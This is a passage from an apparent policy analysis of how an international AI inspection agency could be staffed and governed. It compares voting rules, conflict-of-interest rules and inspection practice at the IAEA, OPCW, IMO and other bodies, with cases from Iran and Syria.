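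An AI agency would lose less technical knowledge through turnover than the OPCW does, because much of what an engineer knows about AI models is out of date within a few years, while an expert on mustard gas shells remains useful for decades. The agency could not easily replace knowledge of the companies, such as which developer always delivers its records late and which logs turned out to be incomplete last time. A ten-year limit for inspectors, with a small permanent staff to keep the case histories, would probably suit it better than a seven-year limit for everyone.

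### Whether officials favour their home countries

The best figures on national favouritism come from the European Union. Each member country nominates one commissioner, who swears to act independently of its government. The economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider (2018) studied the agriculture commissioners, who controlled the largest part of the budget. While a country's national held the post, its share of the whole EU budget was about one percentage point higher, worth some 850 million euros a year. But commissioners are politicians, and many hope to return to politics at home, so the result is weak evidence of how a laboratory analyst on a UN contract would behave.

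Research on the IMF suggests that officials' political views, as well as their nationality, affect its policies. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) followed the officials who led the IMF's work on particular countries as they moved from one country to another. It found that the policies the IMF required changed with the ideology of the official in charge. *Partisan technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard, 2021) found that the IMF demanded less labour market deregulation when its managing director leaned to the left.

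An AI agency could balance nationalities and still have this problem, because inspectors from 60 countries might nearly all believe that the danger from AI is exaggerated, or nearly all believe that it is overwhelming. The agency could use the IMF researchers' method. If it assigned inspectors at random and recorded their verdicts, it could see whether one inspector failed a third of the models she inspected while her colleagues failed a twentieth. At 40 inspections a year, such a pattern would take several years to show, so each team should also include people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

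### Organizations that survive without working

Impartial staff are of little use if they are not good at the job. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) studied 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. It counted an organization as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded as much with each other as their wealth, distance and shared history would predict, and as a zombie if it kept meeting but its members traded less than that. About 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

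Gray expected organizations to survive if they had good staff and enough autonomy to use them. Staff quality is hard to observe, so Gray estimated it from the hardship allowance that the American State Department pays its diplomats in the headquarters city, assuming that able people avoid unpleasant postings. The allowance ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown. Gray measured autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, based on what the staff could do in practice.

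Organizations in attractive cities and those with more autonomy were more likely to be alive, even after Gray allowed for their members' wealth, conflicts and political differences. In models that considered each outcome separately, a bad location was associated with being a zombie, while low autonomy was associated mainly with being dead. That would make good staff especially important for an agency whose members will never let it close.

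However, a hardship allowance reflects crime and the quality of hospitals more directly than it reflects talent. Jakarta, home of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, had an allowance of 25%, and Gray classified that association as alive. Georgetown in Guyana had the same allowance in 2007, and the Caribbean trade body there was in serious trouble. Consultants reported in 2012 that its young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs, leaving an ageing group of committed people at the top.

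The example agency could lose engineers to AI companies in Geneva or Vienna, because two years as an inspector would make them more valuable to those companies. It might then keep holding meetings and issuing certificates with a staff of beginners, and a delegate from Uruguay would have no way of telling that the staff lacked experience.

### Hiring for the example agency

The Noblemaire principle bases UN pay on civil service pay, but an AI agency would compete with companies for staff. In 2026 the OPCW advertised for a director to lead its verification of chemical disarmament, one of its most senior jobs. *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* lists the pay as about 15,950 dollars a month, or roughly 191,000 a year, and OPCW salaries are normally tax-free. In 2025 Anthropic was advertising research posts in San Francisco at over 300,000 dollars, or something like 200,000 after tax.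 An engineer in one of those posts could therefore take home about as much as the OPCW's head of verification, before counting any shares.

The largest difference in pay comes from the shares, which can be worth millions. At the extreme, Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars. No treaty organization will match that, and members would strongly object if one tried.

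Government institutes have had to recruit in the same market. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised most of its technical posts at between 65,000 and 145,000 pounds, including a basic salary and a technical allowance. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both worked at OpenAI. Some very good people will evidently accept much less money for work they think important. The example agency could also pay a technical allowance. At 100,000 dollars a year for each of 200 inspectors, this would cost 20 million dollars a year, or 5% of the 400-million-dollar budget assumed earlier.

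An international AI oversight body could not avoid hiring from the companies it inspects, so it would need rules about recruits' financial interests. Suppose an inspector still owns shares worth 3 million dollars in her former employer, and a harsh report would lower their value by 2%. Signing it would cost her 60,000 dollars, nearly four months' pay for the OPCW's head of verification. A blind trust would not help much, because she would know what went into it. She should have to sell all shares in AI developers and chip makers before she starts. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and if the company buys them back, it could easily do her a favour by overpaying, so an independent valuer should set the price.

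American federal officials generally may not work on matters in which they have a financial interest, and usually may not work on matters involving a former employer for a year. The agency could make that two years. If its 200 inspectors came equally from five developers, 160 could still inspect any one of them. If half came from a single company, only 100 could inspect that company, and those 100 might include most of the inspectors who used to work for its rivals, who could be too harsh. The agency should also cap the share of inspectors it takes from any one developer.

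Companies will also offer to lend engineers, and the agency will be tempted to accept when a new kind of model arrives that nobody on its staff understands. A roster like UNMOVIC's would be a safer way to get help quickly. University researchers from many countries could train with the agency and take contracts for a few weeks at a time, which would also improve the geographical balance of its staff. They would have to declare their research grants, since the same companies fund many of them.

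The hardest rule to write is the one on where inspectors can work after they leave. Banning them from working for any developer for 18 months would make a job offer less useful as a reward, but few engineers would accept 18 months without income in a field that moves so fast, so the agency would have to pay them. With a ten-year limit on service, about 20 of the 200 inspectors would leave each year. If half of them wanted to join a developer, paying each the OPCW director's salary for 18 months would cost about 3 million dollars a year, less than 1% of the budget. Some inspectors would leave before ten years, so the true cost would be higher, but even three times as much would be a small share of the budget. A company could still offer an inspector a job after the 18 months, and an inspector who expected that might be lenient with the company.

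## Whether majority voting protects a body better than consensus

The governments on the board decide what to do with the inspectors' reports, however independent the inspectors are. If the board works by consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member has a veto. Under majority rule, a large enough group of members can act despite the others' objections.

Consensus makes inaction more likely, because a government whose leading developer has broken the safety limits could block the board's response by itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. Majority voting removes this veto, but the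 outvoted governments can then dismiss the result as the work of a hostile bloc.

Theories of failure also disagree about voting rules. Lall treats one government's ability to block decisions as a loss of autonomy, which favours majority voting. Stone's work suggests that a powerful state that keeps losing votes will pursue its aims outside the body, which favours consensus. Principal-agent theory suggests that a board on which every member has a veto will struggle to correct its own staff, so consensus protects the secretariat whether it is honest or careless.

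Consensus also gets harder as a body grows. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting to any finding, independently of the others. A board of 35 would agree on about half of its findings (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), and an assembly of 190 on about 2%. Real governments don't object independently, since allies copy each other and many small states stay silent. But an accused government will nearly always object, so consensus is least likely on the findings that matter most.

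### Four kinds of majority

A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A qualified majority is a larger share, such as two-thirds. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, usually because they pay more. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them with its 17%. Under a double majority, a proposal must win in two groups separately, or by two different measures.

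The treaty also has to settle whether abstentions count. The OPCW does not count them, so a third of its members were able to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani.

### The example agency's board

Suppose all 35 members of the example agency's board vote. A simple majority is 18. A two-thirds majority is 24, so 12 states can block a proposal, even if none of them has an AI industry.

The United States and China would probably want more protection than two votes in 35. The treaty could give it to them by also requiring a simple majority among the AI-producing states on the board.

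| AI-producing states | Votes needed among them | States that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

If only the United States and China count as AI-producing, each has a veto. The board could vote 34 to one to condemn a breach by an American developer, and the motion would still fail. Adding a third country to the group would end both vetoes, and in a group of five, three states would have to vote against a motion to block it.

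Negotiators should therefore expect to argue more about who belongs to the group than about the size of the majority. According to the UN panel's figures that Tanner and colleagues report, a cut-off of 10% of the world's largest AI supercomputing capacity would admit only the United States and China. A 1% cut-off would probably admit several more countries. Counting countries that make chips or chip-making machines would add South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

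Weighting votes by computing power would be worse for everyone except the United States. With about 75% of the votes, it alone could pass anything that needed a two-thirds majority.

A two-member body that requires consensus can work while its members get along. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, settled disputes under their 1991 nuclear arms treaty in a joint commission where both sides had to agree. A later treaty had an equivalent commission, but according to Wasil and colleagues, Russia stopped attending it after October 2021, and inspections had ended too.

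### Who sits on the nuclear board

Governments had a similar argument when they designed the IAEA. Mayhew (2026) traces it through the agency's archives in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*. The draft the United States circulated in 1955 reserved ten of 16 board seats for countries that supplied nuclear technology or material. Israel complained that no major organization chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create a colonial situation. Egypt thought any country claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading source of uranium, replied that without the producers there would be no agency.

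The resulting board started with 23 members and now has 35. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, some of them chosen as the most advanced in their region, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. In 1999 the members agreed to enlarge the board again, but by 2026 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. *IAEA Board Composition*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that some countries can't sit on the board because they belong to none of its regional groups.

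The states that lead in AI could change several times in 27 years. The example agency's treaty should therefore define AI-producing states by a measurable test and have the secretariat apply it every two years, so that recognizing a new producer would not require an amendment.

### From agreement to divided votes

The IAEA's board can decide most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast, but it used to avoid voting when it could. Diplomats called this habit of compromise the "spirit of Vienna". Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, writes that politics had already begun to replace it when he joined the agency in 2002, during the dispute over Iraq. He adds that the Iranian case made matters worse.

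Five votes on Iran and Syria show how much depends on how a treaty counts votes. The 2024 figures come from the Washington Institute's *IAEA Censure Risks Iranian Escalation*, and the 2026 figures from Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026).

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Two-thirds of all 35 members (24)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding Iran in non-compliance, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | No |
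| Reporting Iran to the Security Council, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Reporting Syria to the Security Council, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | No |
| Demanding Iran's cooperation, June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | No |
| Reporting Iran to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | No |

All five resolutions won more than two-thirds of the votes cast. If the IAEA had required two-thirds of all members, only the 2006 resolution would have passed, and the 2026 one would have failed by a single vote. Under a strict consensus rule, none would have passed.

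But the size of the majority mattered less than whether it included Russia and China. In 2006 both voted with the majority, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran that December. In 2011 both voted against reporting Syria, and the Council took no action. Both voted no again in September 2026, and since each has a veto in the Council, Geo News considers concrete action unlikely. Majority voting let the IAEA's board reach a decision, but any action afterwards depended on agreement among the great powers, which the voting rule could not produce.

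Iran's mission in Vienna objected in 2026 that the IAEA board had "nonconsensually adopted" a political resolution. A foreign ministry spokesman said the resolution would only politicize the agency further, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This is the usual complaint against majority voting, and it has some merit when a third of the board does not vote in favour. But Iran also rejected the 2006 decision, which Russia and China supported. A larger majority will rarely persuade an accused government to accept a finding, but it is more useful for persuading countries that have not taken sides.

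Agreement also doesn't prove that nobody applied pressure. Rauf recalls ambassadors coming to his office after threats to their careers. They were expected to support an inspection agreement for a country outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost certainly India, whose agreement the board approved without a vote in August 2008. Rauf also writes that one chair of the board lost the job under outside pressure because the chair's delegation had abstained on a resolution instead of supporting it. A divided vote at least leaves a record of who disagreed.

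### A double majority that nobody has used

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without new ratifications. They must try for consensus first, but may vote if that fails.

Under the Montreal Protocol's original rule, an adjustment needed two-thirds of the votes cast, from countries that together consumed at least half of the controlled chemicals. Rich countries consumed most of them, so a few large economies could have blocked what nearly everyone else wanted. In 1990 the members agreed to keep the two-thirds threshold but replace the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other members. This moved the veto from the biggest consumers to each of the two groups. China joined the protocol in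 1991 and India in 1992.

Members have adjusted the protocol several times since then, always by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a government that expects to lose has good reason to settle. But chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and a fund created in 1990 paid developing countries' extra costs. The fund probably did more than the voting rule to bring in China and India, but the effects of the fund and the rule are hard to separate because both were part of the same bargain.

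Conditions are less favourable for AI. A developer that gives up a dangerous model may have no safe substitute to sell, and no obvious fund could compensate the United States or China for losing a lead.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization postponed adopting a climate plan that a majority had supported, even though its voting rules allowed that majority to win. The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, included a fuel standard and had won 80% of the votes cast in April 2025. That October, Saudi Arabia proposed the one-year postponement, arguing that the organization could not adopt the plan as "a divided house". The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). It would have failed if four of its supporters had switched sides.

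The voting rules helped the opponents, because adjourning took a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast, while adopting the plan would have taken two-thirds, or about 71 if as many countries had voted. Brazil's delegate argued that a delay would amount to rejection, because much of the text would need redrafting. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* notes that the adjournment also held up unrelated measures, including limits on air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic. The example agency could prevent such easy delays by requiring the same majority to postpone a decision as to adopt it.

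The voting rules were the same in April and October, so they can't explain why support fell. The American threats are the obvious explanation. By October they had escalated to include sanctions, port fees and visa restrictions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). China, India and Panama, which had backed the plan in April, voted to adjourn in October, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

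Researchers at University College London are more cautious in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, calling American and Saudi pressure central but the full explanation difficult to untangle. Many countries that had been negative about adoption returned the following week to work on the details of how the plan would operate. That looks more like fear of voting for the plan than opposition to it.

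A secret ballot would make such threats harder to carry out, since a government can't easily punish a vote it can't see. The IAEA's board chooses its director-general this way. But a secret ballot also hides a government's vote from its own citizens, so the example agency should probably use it only for appointments and motions to delay.

In 2026 the members sought consensus again. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that most of those who spoke in a working group that November still supported the plan's main design. The organization had reserved 4 December to resume the adjourned session but used the day for its regular committee meeting, so there was no vote. Members settled for an outline of a new package. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline drops the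 plan's two levels of targets for the first years. It would also let shipping companies invest in clean projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest.

The organization's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines, applying the rules and checking compliance (reported in Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This worry is reasonable because governments have to enforce shipping rules in their own ports and on their own ships. Tonga feared that the delay would only move the main disputes to the next session.

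Nobody knows whether the plan could still have won two-thirds of the votes. But the members acted as if they needed consensus, and a minority got much of what a veto would have given it. The FAO's members can also decide by majority but seldom do. The founders of an AI agency should therefore not assume that governments will use a voting rule just because the treaty contains one.

### What a majority cannot do

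Majority voting may be useless against a state whose cooperation the agency needs. Before the shipping vote, President Trump wrote that the United States would not adhere to the plan "in any way, shape, or form". If the example agency's board outvoted Washington and Washington then expelled the inspectors, the agency would lose access to about three-quarters of the computing power it was created to monitor. Consensus would at least keep the most powerful members in the agency, where inspectors can see some of what they do.

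The strength of this argument depends on how often consensus would block the agency and how likely a powerful member is to leave. Suppose that the agency could report 40% of the breaches in the world under consensus, because governments would block the rest, and 90% under majority voting. If the United States left, the agency would cover only a quarter of the computing power. Let p be the chance that majority voting drives the United States out. If breaches are spread in proportion to computing power, majority voting does better as long as

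0.9 × (1 − 0.75p) > 0.4.

Majority voting remains the better choice until p, the chance of losing the United States, reaches about 74%. If China would leave whenever the United States did, that limit falls to about 62%. If consensus blocked fewer findings, so that the agency could report 70% of breaches, a 30% chance of losing only the United States would be enough to make consensus the better choice.

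These percentages are invented, but they show that the case for consensus can hold even if an American departure is not certain. It holds only if the board would still approve a good share of findings by consensus, which is doubtful for findings about the United States or China. Full consensus is also a poorly targeted way to keep those two countries in, because it gives vetoes to more than 30 other board members, most of whom could leave without much effect on what the inspectors see.

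### Approving science line by line

Governments reach consensus on difficult findings at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. Scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then review the summary line by line, and any delegate can object to a sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict the chapters.

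In April 2014, government delegates removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income from one IPCC summary. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject because each passage made at least one government uncomfortable. But the delegates could not rewrite the full chapters, and the IPCC published those with the material that had been cut from the summary.

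Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they cannot easily dismiss them later as foreign propaganda, an advantage few scientific bodies have. That may justify losing a lot of detail in a report that comes out every six or seven years and names no culprit. But the example agency would be accusing a particular company, perhaps days before a model's release, and under the same rule that company's government could veto any line.

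### Letting inspectors name the culprit

The best evidence that a voting rule can change the outcome comes from the dispute over who used chemical weapons in Syria, which came before two bodies with different rules. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate.

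Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto. In June 2018 a special session decided by 82 votes to 24 that the OPCW's staff should identify those responsible. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. Under consensus it would have failed, because Russia and Syria voted against it.

The members voted to give the staff this task, but did not vote on each report that followed. In April 2020 the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and no government could stop it from saying so. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia called the team illegitimate, and its veto still prevented the Security Council from imposing sanctions. Majority voting therefore made an official finding of responsibility possible, but had much less effect on what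 happened to Syria.

### Separating findings from penalties

The example agency could adopt this division from the start. Inspectors' technical findings would go to every member without a vote. The board would vote only on penalties, such as recommending that members stop using a developer's models, and each penalty would need 24 of the board's 35 votes.

If inspectors found that an American developer had trained a model above the agreed limit, the United States might block a joint penalty with the help of 11 allies on the board. But the agency would still have done its job of finding breaches and making them known. Every other government would have the finding, and Kenya or Germany could restrict the model without anybody's permission. Insurers and customers could react too.

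The division would also give the founders something to offer the United States and China. If both countries gave up any power to stop a finding, the founders could let each of them veto penalties. They could do this by requiring a majority in an AI-producing group made up of only those two countries, where both would have to agree. The agency would lose little, because it could not have forced either country to accept a penalty anyway, and each country would gain reliable information about the other. Smaller states would object, with good reason, that their own developers could be punished while American and Chinese ones could not.

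Governments that lost control of individual findings would try harder to control the process that produces them. The board would still choose the director-general, approve the budget and perhaps approve the tests, so a majority could weaken the inspectors without voting on a case. Findings that never lead to a penalty may also lose their effect, as developers learn that a bad report does them little harm.

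A mistaken finding would be a more urgent problem, because nobody could stop its publication. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections suggest a remedy. One member can demand such an inspection of another at short notice, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Opponents of an inspection therefore have to collect the votes. The example agency's board could have a similar power to delay a finding for ten days while a second team repeats the test. A delay would need three-quarters of the board, or 27 votes, so any nine members could insist on immediate publication. The board should have little trouble finding 27 votes to delay a finding with an obvious error, while a government that merely disliked a finding would have to persuade 26 others.

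## Whether inspectors should judge or only measure

If inspectors can publish their findings without a vote, the definition of a finding matters a lot. A finding could be a measurement, such as "The model solved 37 of 50 test problems", or a judgement, such as "The model gives substantial help in building a biological weapon". A judgement like that could cost a company billions of dollars. The example agency could report only measurements and leave governments to judge them, or its inspectors could both measure and judge.

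Principal-agent theory supports measurement, because a delegate can check a number more easily than an opinion. Lall's results support leaving judgement to staff, because governments that interpret the data themselves will tend to see what suits them. Barnett and Finnemore would doubt that measuring and judging can be fully separated, because choosing the 50 problems already required judgement. If a developer chose them, industry capture would also be a concern.

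### Where politics can enter

An inspection has five steps, and a government or company can distort any one of them while the other four stay honest.

| Step | How pressure could distort it at the example agency |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A group of allied governments sends tips about its rivals' data centres and none about its own. |
| Gaining access | The host government gives visas to beginners and delays the experienced inspectors. |
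| Collecting data | A company lawyer sits in on every interview with an engineer. |
| Interpreting the data | A manager asks for a second opinion on every harsh reading but never on a lenient one. |
| Declaring a breach | The director-general holds back a finding until a trade summit is over. |

Distortion is hardest to detect in the choice of targets, because an inspection that nobody proposed leaves no record. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but that the OPCW did not officially investigate the alleged violations.

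### What bias costs

In a hypothetical example, the agency carries out 1,000 inspections, and the developer is in breach in 100 of them. The inspectors catch 80 of the breaches (80%) and raise false alarms in 45 of the other 900 inspections (5%). They therefore make 125 accusations, of which 80 (64%) are correct.

Governments then press the inspectors to be tougher, and the false-alarm rate rises to 20%. The inspectors still catch 80 breaches, but they now also accuse 180 innocent developers. Only 31% of their accusations (80 of 260) are correct. This helps guilty developers, who can truthfully say that most of the agency's accusations are false.

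If the pressure affects only half of the developers, say those from unpopular countries, accusations are right 42% of the time overall. An outsider who can't tell which cases came under pressure has to discount every accusation, including those made without pressure.

Pressure to be lenient is harder to notice. If inspectors catch only 40% of breaches instead of 80%, the share of cleared developers that are in breach rises from about 2% to 7%. A clean report would still be right 93% of the time, even though the inspectors were missing most breaches.

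### Sharing the data and leaving the verdict to governments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna comes closest to measuring without judging. Its treaty dates from 1996 but has not taken effect, because nine more countries, including the United States, China and Russia, must still ratify it. A preparatory commission already runs about 300 monitoring stations around the world. Some record vibrations in the ground or sound in the sea and air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases.

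The commission's staff send member states the data and a list of the events they have located. They can help a government analyse an event, but the treaty leaves the final judgement of what it was to the states. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2017, the staff reported an unusual seismic event and its size, and governments called it a nuclear test. This division makes it hard for an accused state to claim that the organization judged it unfairly.

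Shared data can also help outsiders correct a powerful government. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Independent seismologists used data from several countries to locate the event under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. It was probably an earthquake, and by November a panel of experts advising the CIA had agreed that it was not a nuclear test.

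A host government can still interfere with what the sensors send. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary.

The example agency could not copy this design for most of its work. Many universities employ seismologists who can read the test-ban data, but most of the agency's members could not check the test records of a new model. If the verdict were left to governments, the United States and China would in practice decide it.

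### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA reports conclusions as well as measurements. Governments declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the declarations, and the secretariat reports whether it can account for all of the material. The board then decides whether a problem amounts to non-compliance.

Iran has disputed almost every step of this process. In September 2023 it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working on its enrichment plants. Its agreement with the IAEA allowed this, and Iran said it was responding to political abuse of the agency by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, called the move disproportionate and unprecedented. Without these experienced colleagues, the remaining inspectors could notice less, even if they were honest.

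In November 2024 the board asked Grossi for a comprehensive report on Iran by the following spring, and he delivered it on 31 May 2025. His staff concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. They also reported no credible indications that a similar programme was still going on. Iran said the report relied on forged Israeli documents. Israel's prime minister had publicly named one of the sites, a warehouse, in 2018, which influenced where the inspectors looked, but they found the uranium traces there in samples they took themselves the next year.

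On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News. On 17 June Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Two days later an Iranian spokesman replied that this statement had come too late. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

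The resolution probably did not cause the attack, since Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations the previous November. The timing of Grossi's report is weak evidence that he was biased, because the board had set the deadline. Jean Krasno, a political scientist who campaigns for a woman to lead the UN, questions that timing in PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), asking why Grossi chose that moment to repeat what everyone already knew about Iran.

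Iran has nevertheless accused him of it repeatedly. It filed a formal complaint with the UN Security Council over his failure to condemn Israeli threats against nuclear sites, according to Ynet News' *Iran files complaint against IAEA chief*. In Politis' *Iran Accuses IAEA of Politicising Oversight of Nuclear Programme*, a deputy foreign minister says Grossi never condemned the American and Israeli attacks either, and calls him "fully aligned with the United States and the West". Another official complained that some countries use the IAEA's reports to build legal cases against others, although the reports are partly meant for that purpose (Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026)).

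In Arab News' *Iran 'is not and was not' developing nuclear weapons*, Grossi says, "Our reports reflect technical facts, not political judgments." He is right that his statements about air strikes have no bearing on whether a sample contains uranium. But a report that weighs more than twenty years of incomplete evidence involves judgement, even if that judgement is not political, and he might persuade more people by admitting this.

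### Inspections after the strikes

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025. A deal signed in Cairo that September would have brought inspectors back, but Iran cancelled it in November after the IAEA's board passed another resolution. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American aircraft struck Iran again on 10 June. Later that day the board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand full access, according to Ynet News' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

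By late November inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the board the only inspections in the past quarter had taken place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the IAEA cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began.

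The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say there is no technical reason to keep the inspectors out. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions permit. It calls normal inspection under continuing attack "materially impracticable" in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report from its state broadcaster, PressTV. Its envoy in Vienna argues in PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect.

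That argument explains the lost access better than the September referral. A foreign ministry spokesman told Iranian television that any supposed non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, Xinhua reports. But according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the board referred Iran for failing to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the IAEA had been asking about since 2019.

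Iran has a stronger case on confidentiality. It complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme, according to Newsday. An air force could use an inspector's report on where the uranium is to choose its targets. It could use the example agency's map of data centres in the same way, so the agency should keep exact locations out of the findings it sends to members.

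### A director who wants another job

Grossi's candidacy to lead the UN added to the suspicion. On 25 November 2025 the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council asked candidates with jobs in the UN system to consider suspending their work. Argentina nominated Grossi the next day. He replied that he had considered suspending his work but would stay in his post.

A former UN official told PassBlue that Russia, which can veto any candidate for UN Secretary-General, might tell Grossi to back off over Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian control. Another former official, Sam Daws, defended him as "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant". Iran opposed his candidacy that December (Vilches Arguello, 2025, *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy*). Its UN envoy argued that someone who would not condemn attacks on nuclear sites could not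 do the job "without political bias or fear of powerful States" (Iran Daily, *Iranian envoy calls for ʻfair processʼ in selecting next UN chief*).

The Security Council still had not agreed on the next secretary-general by early December 2026. In its latest straw poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged Grossi and eight discouraged him, including three permanent members, who have a veto (ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026)).

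Nobody has shown that Grossi's candidacy changed any IAEA report. He also needed the support of governments that voted on opposite sides over Iran, so it is unclear which side he would have favoured. But the head of an inspection agency should not need favours from the governments it inspects. The single seven-year term proposed earlier for the example agency's director-general could make this problem worse, because a director who cannot be re-elected will probably want another job. The treaty should bar the director-general from seeking any other international post until a year after leaving.

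### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed some of its sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. In March 2019 the inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible.

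Two gas cylinders found in apartment buildings were crucial evidence, because only the government and its allies had aircraft that could have dropped them. In May 2019 someone leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an experienced OPCW inspector, who thought it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand. In an email leaked later, another inspector complained that edits to a draft report had misrepresented the facts.

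Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, said that Henderson's assessment fell outside the inspectors' mandate because it pointed towards who was responsible. But the published report included outside experts' analysis of how the cylinders had damaged the buildings, and that analysis also pointed towards who was responsible. The rule against judging responsibility had made it easier to leave out an awkward opinion.

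An official inquiry reported in February 2020 that the two inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. It examined the leaks and did not reassess the science. Arias said that the two were not whistle-blowers, that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team, and that the other man had left before most of the analysis. Henderson insisted that he had been part of the team. In October 2020 Russia invited José Bustani, the OPCW's former head, to speak in support of the dissenters at the Security Council, but its members voted not to hear him.

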